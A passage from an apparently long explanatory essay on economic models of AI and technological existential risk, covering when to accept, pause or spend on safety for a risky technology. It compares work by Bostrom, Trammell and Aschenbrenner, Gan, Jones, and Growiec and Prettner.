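or 5.1 percent in this example. Discounting no longer cancels, because it gives more weight to early arrivals, when the society is poorer and more willing to gamble. A commitment to accept a 5 percent risk is a mistake if the technology turns out to arrive more than about 18 years from now, when the cutoff at arrival is below 5 percent. A treaty or law that settles the matter in advance should therefore tighten its risk limit as the years pass.

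*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar treatment of uncertain dates. In each period there is a fixed chance that the world leaves its present era of science for another, whose expected value is the same whenever it begins. Until then, the world enjoys the current period's utility and faces a fixed chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If q is the chance of staying in the present era for another period and d is the chance of catastrophe, the value of the future is

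V(t) = utility in period t + q × (1 − d) × V(t+1) + (1 − q) × value of the next era

Assuming a constant value makes sense for a technology that brings infinite consumption, because life at the upper limit of utility is worth the same whenever it starts. The cutoff falls with time because refusing becomes more attractive, and this formula doesn't include the option to refuse. Adding the danger before arrival to the fixed-date model would not change the decision at T, because a society that reaches T has already survived that danger. The decision would change if the danger would otherwise continue after T and the technology removed it.

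### Growth before the technology arrives

A society that cannot change the arrival date can still affect how rich it is by then. Suppose the technology arrives in year 35 and ordinary growth is 2 percent from then on. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the highest risk worth accepting at arrival is 5.0 percent if consumption has grown by 1 percent a year, 3.5 percent if it has grown by 2 percent, and 2.5 percent if it has grown by 3 percent. If the actual risk is 3 percent, a society that grew by 1 or 2 percent a year should accept the technology and one that grew by 3 percent should refuse it, so faster growth beforehand can keep a society from risking everyone's lives.

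This does not justify slowing growth to make the technology acceptable. From year 35 on, the fastest-growing society expects 341.3 units if it refuses, while the society that grew at 2 percent expects 339.5 if it accepts. The richer society refuses because its future without the technology is already better than what the poorer society can expect from taking the risk.

Growth may also make the technology arrive sooner, since richer economies can afford more research. If the technology appears whenever consumption reaches twice its present level, the cutoff at arrival is 3.6 percent however quickly the economy grows. The benefit of growing first depends on the arrival date being independent of growth.

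### Other models that take the date as given

McAleese observes that most earlier research tried to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and paid less attention to which date would be best. He asks how the date affects the total risk of existential catastrophe, without weighing that risk against consumption. On his figures, a year's delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk, while natural disasters such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 points. Delay would be worthwhile if natural disasters were the only other danger, but he warns that engineered pathogens and other new technologies could change this conclusion.

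Growiec and Prettner compare welfare with and without an AI takeover at time zero. Their planner decides as if the technology were available now, so the comparison leaves out the effect of growing richer before it arrives. If utility is bounded above, a later arrival would lower the risk their planner tolerates for the sake of higher consumption alone.

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), consumption grows at a constant rate until a singularity arrives, and households have CRRA utility with γ above 1. They cannot refuse the technology, but they can buy stock in AI companies to hedge against the singularity reducing their share of total consumption. Much of the industry's equity is not for sale to them, however. The model explains share prices and does not give a risk cutoff, but it shows how individuals might prepare for a date they cannot influence.

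Gan assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate and that AI would reach each level of capability on a known date if developers went at full speed. A regulator can delay each date by at most a year, because a rival would catch up during a longer delay. With γ = 2, a year of ordinary growth lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption only from 7.1 to 7.0 percent, so safety research during the delay matters far more than getting richer.

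Gan's model also shows how a laboratory can use a short delay to do more safety research. The laboratory can first devote all of its computing power to safety, then repeat the development path that it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for additional safety research.

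### Bostrom's pause after a fixed date

Bostrom separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes available from any deliberate pause between availability and full launch. He treats availability as fixed at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years from now, because it depends mainly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. Company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause. As in the fullest version of his basic model, he assumes that people discount the future at 3 percent, that life is twice as good after a successful launch, and that extra life-years have slightly diminishing value.

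The speed of safety research varies by stage. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and they cut the remaining risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it in their work. The rate then jumps to 70 percent a year for 3.6 months and 25 percent a year for the following year. As the easier problems run out, it slows to 5 or 10 percent for five years and to 2 percent after that. On this schedule, research removes 48 percent of the remaining risk in the first 1.3 years after AGI becomes available, which would take nearly 13 years at 5 percent a year.

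The table gives Bostrom's best pauses when the slower rate of 5 percent applies both before availability and in the five-year stage. The top row lists the risks of launching today.

| AGI available | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
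| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because progress slows abruptly at those points and further waiting adds less safety. The precise lengths therefore follow from the assumed schedule of progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no data.

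The pause is shorter when AGI becomes available later, because research has already reduced the risk. For an initial risk of 50 percent, his schedule implies launching when the risk has fallen to 26 percent if AGI is available now, 20 percent if it takes 5 years, 16 percent if it takes 10, and 10 percent if it takes 20. These risks are all far above the cutoffs for consumption at γ = 2, because his model includes centuries of extra life for people alive today and gives no weight to later generations.

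A later arrival date thus lowers the risk in Bostrom's model, while in the extension of Jones's model it makes the society less willing to take a risk. Suppose a technology that would make consumption infinite would carry a 20 percent risk today, and γ = 2. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the society should accept the technology if it arrives at least 12 years from now. If research cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year, the technology must arrive at least 33 years from now. If it arrives sooner and refusal is final, the society should still refuse it.

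### When people can choose both dates

Bostrom also considers a case where people can bring forward the date AGI becomes available, but not delay it. They should then bring it forward unless the initial risk is very high. For example, suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and AGI would normally take 20 years. If people can't change when AGI becomes available, they should pause for 11 months once it does and launch after almost 21 years, at a risk of 10 percent. If they can bring it forward, they should develop AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, 1 in 40 per year, about 41 percent of people alive today would die before the later launch and 3 percent before the earlier one. Bringing AGI forward therefore raises their chance of living to see a successful launch from 53 to 72 percent.

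Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy makes sense only if most useful safety work has to wait for the finished system and if faster development does not make that system more dangerous. A planner who also cared about later generations would object that the chance of extinction has risen by 16 percentage points. Even on Bostrom's own terms, high initial risks weaken the case for speed. If AGI would take 5 years and the initial risk is 80 percent, people gain nothing by speeding it up and should still pause for 2.2 years.

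The best length for a pause also depends on how many people die during it. Suppose AGI takes 5 years and the initial risk is 50 percent. If other medical advances had cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400 by then, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, an initial risk of 80 percent would justify a pause of 1.3 years instead of 2.2. Some readers of Bostrom's post on LessWrong add that he ignores brain preservation. If a later AI could revive people from preserved brains, they would lose much less by dying before launch, and longer pauses would be easier to justify.

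### Testing during the pause

In another version, people do not know how risky AGI will be when it becomes available. They give equal probability to seven values from 1 to 99 percent. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time, so the tests identify very dangerous systems well but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

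With testing, the best plan is a rule that responds to the results instead of a fixed launch date. If AGI takes 5 years and research proceeds at the slower rate, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, where AGI is available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 percent, because people no longer hold back systems that pass. Expected utility rises by 1.3 percent in the first case and 3.0 percent in the second. A society that has to accept or refuse AGI for good on the arrival date would lose this benefit, along with the rapid safety progress of the first months.

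Whether anyone could pause for that long is less certain. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at a few months. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause of 3.6 months fits within that lead, but a pause of 1.3 years would require the rival to stop too.

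## Spending on safety when technology advances regardless

If nobody can refuse or delay a new technology, risk cutoffs no longer determine whether it is adopted, but people can still choose how much consumption to give up to make it safer. That choice depends on γ and v, as the cutoffs do, but sometimes in the opposite direction. People with low curvature would be the most willing to gamble on a technology they could refuse, but they may also have the most reason to pay for safety when they cannot refuse it.

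### Why danger might rise and then fall

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who controls precautions but not progress. Technology, A, grows at a fixed rate g and sets the most that people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of this maximum that they actually consume, so consumption is

C = A × x

Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous but productive methods. The hazard rate is

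δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants. For any given x, better technology makes the world more dangerous, while a lower x makes it safer.

The model assumes that β is larger than α. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming the same share, x, of what they could, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount, x halves and so does the hazard (2 × 1/4 = 1/2). Progress therefore always lets society become safer without becoming poorer. If β were no larger than α, holding consumption constant would not reduce the hazard, and only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent a catastrophe.

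Giving up another 1 percent of consumption costs 1 percent of u′(C)C in utility and lowers the hazard by β percent. If V is the expected value of the future for a society that has survived so far, the planner should add precautions until

u′(C)C = β × δ × V

While people are poor and technology is not very dangerous, the left side is larger even with no precautions, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the future becomes more valuable and, if γ is above 1, u′(C)C falls. Precautions eventually become worthwhile, and from then on the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

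Their simulation uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and growth and discount rates of 2 percent. They choose the other constants so that v is about 4 today and the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. With these values, the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is about 65 percent. The table shows the path their formulas imply.

| Years from now | Hazard per year | Possible consumption given up | Consumption relative to today |
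|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | None | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | None | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.12% | 61% | 2.9 |
| 300 | 0.05% | 97% | 14 |

About nine tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, because the hazard falls slowly, eventually by only 0.4 percent a year. The abrupt start of precautions is an artefact of the formula, which gives the first dollar of safety spending only a modest effect. If the first precautions were extremely effective, society would start spending sooner, and the hazard could keep rising for a while as spending grew.

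### Why survival requires γ above 1

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. In this model, whether the total is finite depends on γ.

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does V. But u′(C)C falls towards zero as consumption grows, so the planner's rule requires δ to fall towards zero at a steady percentage rate, which makes its total over time finite.

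Under log utility, u′(C)C is constant while V grows roughly in proportion to time. With the simulation's other parameters, the hazard approaches 1/t after t years. Each tenfold increase in t then divides the chance of survival by ten, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as u′(C)C and the hazard settles at a constant level. At γ = 0.7 that level is 0.3 percent a year, so humanity would survive about 330 years on average. If technology were frozen at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would survive 1,000 years on average. Progress can therefore shorten humanity's expected lifespan when utility has no upper limit, because people keep finding more consumption worth the danger.

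Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they focus on γ above 1 because it produces the important results and matches evidence from Chetty and others. But Chetty's estimates average 0.71, and at that value extinction is certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. New products raise a similar doubt because they would slow the shift towards safety that the model predicts.

### Whether faster progress is safer

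If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, advancing twice as fast through a dangerous period halves the time spent in it and therefore the risk. Stopping would eventually make catastrophe certain, since even a small hazard keeps adding up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

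Very slow progress has the same result as stopping. If technology grew in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, survival would be possible with the simulation's parameters only for k above 5.

With a planner in charge, faster progress helps in two further ways. It makes people rich enough for strong precautions sooner, and it makes them more careful now because they expect a better future. In the simulation, a sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

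That benefit appears only after about a century. The leap skips the next ten years, when the hazard is between 0.11 and 0.13 percent, but it also brings the peak closer. On the same formulas, it raises the risk of catastrophe over the next 50 years by about 0.3 percentage points. The simulation therefore gives someone who expects the decisive dangers within decades no reason to speed up technology. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to the time scale of the first draft, asking why its graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI usually consider the next 20 to 100.

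### Dangers of having a technology and of developing it

The argument for speed applies to state hazard, which comes from having a technology. Step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, comes from developing a new one. They represent it by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ.

If ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. Jones's models of dangerous growth are of this type. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles total risk. This might happen if researchers running many experiments at once had less time to learn from each.

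Once precautions are under way, the threshold changes, and a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 when β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Faster development makes people more cautious, and the model assumes that a single precaution protects against every experiment in progress. That assumption is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

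Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful claim in the December 2025 version. According to its abstract, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces cumulative risk. They add, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. The basic model of precautions seems to remain, since *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the 2025 version as one in which humanity can avoid extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

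A small example shows how such a rate arises. Suppose existing technologies carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year however fast the economy grows. Suppose also that new developments add 0.025 percent a year when technology grows at 2 percent a year, and that this added hazard rises with the square of the growth rate. The table gives the cumulative hazard over the time technology takes to double.

| Growth rate | Years to double | Hazard per year | Cumulative hazard |
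|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.11% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.125% | 4.3% |
| 4% | 17 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 9 | 0.5% | 4.3% |

Growth of 4 percent is safest here. If the hazard from new developments were 16 times as high, the safest rate would be 1 percent. The claim that the best rate is positive therefore gives little guidance until someone measures the two kinds of hazard.

### When acceleration is fatal

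Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress destroys any chance of survival. Suppose the hazard is proportional to A × x, where x now stands for policies and tools that improve at a fixed pace over calendar time, however fast technology advances. Let x = 1/(1 + t)² and A = (1 + t)^k, and let the hazard start at 10 percent a year. If k = 1/2, the hazards add up to 0.2 over all time and humanity survives with probability 82 percent. If k = 3/2, technology advances too fast for these protections, so the hazards add up to infinity and catastrophe is certain.

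This example seems closer to many people's worries about AI than the main model does. Treaties, regulators and an understanding of how AI systems behave may all take time to develop, however much the economy grows. Gan models one such protection, a stock of safety knowledge that a laboratory builds up through research. In his scenario, AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A plan that starts with safety research and delays each advance by at most a year cuts this to 8 percent, even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on hazard and delay. Under this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. These numbers are based on a forecasting group's judgements, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

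In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner, so they do not oppose regulation. They also point out that society can speed up some technologies while slowing others. Supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of progress.

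### Objections to the planner

Aschenbrenner argued in an early draft that humanity might be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the draft. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, he considered this the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but objected that the draft made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology.

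Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers Thorstad's doubt. In that model, technology directly raises the hazard, which falls only when a richer society chooses to take more precautions. But this reply works only if β exceeds α. Thorstad's doubt then becomes whether precautions can keep up with dangerous technology, and the model assumes they can.

Rivalry between states is another problem. Suppose two equal states each control half of the hazard and care only about their own citizens. Each bears the full cost of its precautions but counts only half of the lives they protect. In the simulation, the chance of survival would fall from about 65 percent to roughly 50 percent. The hazard would still decline in the long run if γ were above 1, because both states would grow richer and more cautious. A race could do more damage if the state that spent less on safety gained a lead.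 *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that there is currently no credible way to coordinate, and that an agreement within the United States would fail unless China and others joined.

Actual governments may also be far less careful than the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that present policy falls far short of what ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. They reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. If governments are merely slow or somewhat selfish, the argument for progress can still hold. If safety never responds to wealth, there is no Kuznets curve.

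### The best share of income to spend

The Kuznets curve describes centuries. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks what people should spend over the next decade or so, assuming that AI will arrive and that they care only about their own lives. Extinction may happen once, at the end of the period, and spending until then makes it less likely. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

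s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. Jones puts the value of remaining life at 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the formula gives 1.8 percent.

Jones's full calibration assumes a risk of 1 percent after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With γ = 2, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones then draws 10 million random combinations of parameters, with risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk is small and spending hardly reduces it. Giving weight to one future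 generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4 percent.

The calculations in this March 2025 draft appear to contain a unit error. At the $85,000 of GDP per person that Jones uses, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. But for someone who values their life at $10 million, lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The model treats ten years of income as one unit of spending but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it is.

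With consistent units, the best share of GDP to spend on safety in the 1 percent case is zero. The unit error has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten, so the best share is 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. Those two risks are the median estimates from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. His case for very large spending therefore holds if the researchers are right, but not at the lower risks he presents as conservative.

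A simpler test does not require the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for a year costs $850 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 1 in 12,000. Spending at that rate for ten years would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), concludes that spending at least this much can be justified in most of the cases it considers.

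### How curvature affects safety spending

Jones's formula, with consistent units, shows the effect of γ when people cannot refuse the technology. The table assumes a 10 percent risk and otherwise uses his baseline figures. The last column assumes that spending a given share of GDP reduces risk by as much as it does today.

| Curvature γ | Consumption stays the same | Survivors consume ten times as much | Society is already ten times as rich |
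|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 16% | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% | 55% |

If consumption stays the same, γ has little effect on safety spending, though it has a large effect on the cutoffs for infinite consumption. Higher curvature slightly reduces spending because giving up consumption hurts more.

If survivors will become much richer, people with log utility should spend the most on safety, because they value the coming abundance more and so lose more if they die before it arrives. But if society is already rich when it faces the danger, high curvature greatly increases spending because v rises faster with wealth, which is the mechanism behind the Kuznets curve.

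Which case applies to AI depends on whether wealth or danger comes first. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), now an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, gives reason to think that danger may come first, because tasks that resist automation slow the gains but may not slow the harm. In the working-paper version, Jones suggests that someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The title of Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's view of the gains. Jones has since moved to Anthropic, which gives him an interest in the subject.

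At 2 percent growth, consumption rises by about half in 20 years. This raises v from 6 to 9.4 with γ = 2, but only to 6.4 with log utility. Society would become somewhat more willing to pay for safety, but would not be close to the wealth at which the planner in the Kuznets curve model gives up most potential consumption.

### Tolerated risk and willingness to pay

*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk a planner would tolerate if society could refuse advanced AI, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if society could not refuse it. In the central case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent.

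The planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45 percent under log utility, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent for γ = 1.5, but its table and discussion both give 0.28.) Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, society should develop such AI only if it is almost completely safe.

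The figures for γ above 1 depend heavily on the level of consumption at which life becomes no better than death. Growiec and Prettner set that level to 1, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000, so life would be worth living on little more than a dollar a year. The table shows the implied value of a year of life, v, and recalculates the tolerated risk with v set to 6.

| Curvature γ | Implied v | Tolerated risk in the paper | Tolerated risk if v = 6 |
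|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | About 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | About 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Nobody would give up 430 years of consumption for one more year of life. With a realistic v, tolerance still falls steeply as γ rises, but the planner no longer demands near-perfect safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same utility function and avoid this problem by setting initial consumption to match evidence on v.

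The same correction also affects the result for delayed extinction. At γ = 1.5, the paper's planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone only if it did so at least 196 years after taking over. With v at 6, the minimum delay is about 63 years. Both figures depend on the 3 percent discount rate, which gives little weight to the distant future.

If society cannot refuse the technology, the planner would give up a large share of consumption to remove the risk of extinction. Under log utility, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year. Adding a 10 percent risk of extinction after 50 years raises this to 93.9 percent. With both risks at 1 percent, the planner would still give up about 25 percent. For γ above 1, Growiec and Prettner report that the planner would give up almost everything. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, removing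 the 10 percent risk is worth 91 percent.

These sacrifices are less drastic than they sound, because consumption is growing by 30 percent a year. If people gave up 87.5 percent of their consumption forever, the first years would be very hard, but consumption would return to its present level within seven years and then keep rising. At ordinary growth rates, that recovery would take a century.

Willingness to pay is the most that society should give for complete safety if it could be bought, which is different from the amount worth spending. Jones's optimal spending shares are much lower because he assumes that spending removes only part of the risk, with diminishing returns.

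### What society actually spends

Estimates of actual spending are old and incomplete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's figure of about $100 million spent worldwide on reducing existential risk in 2020. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI that year, and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. It also reports that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Spending and staff have surely grown since then, but so has the effort to make AI more capable.

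According to an article in DT Next, actual spending is 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. If his benchmark is 1 percent of American GDP, spending comes to about $90 million a year. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones says in an article in Quality Digest.

The cost of safety includes more than direct spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that regulation also makes people give up consumption, for example when it keeps a profitable but dangerous product off the market. Many measures against smaller disasters, such as hospital capacity and disease monitoring, also protect against extinction. Counting all of this would narrow the gap, although nobody has shown that the total for AI comes close to 1 percent of GDP.

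Spending more than these amounts can be justified even if the estimated risk is low. The United States has about 340 million people. If each values their life at $10 million, another $100 million a year is worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 34 million. To be worthwhile, spending 8 percent of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion a year, would have to lower it by about 1 in 1,500 each year. It is unknown whether safety research could use that much money and still reduce the risk by that much.
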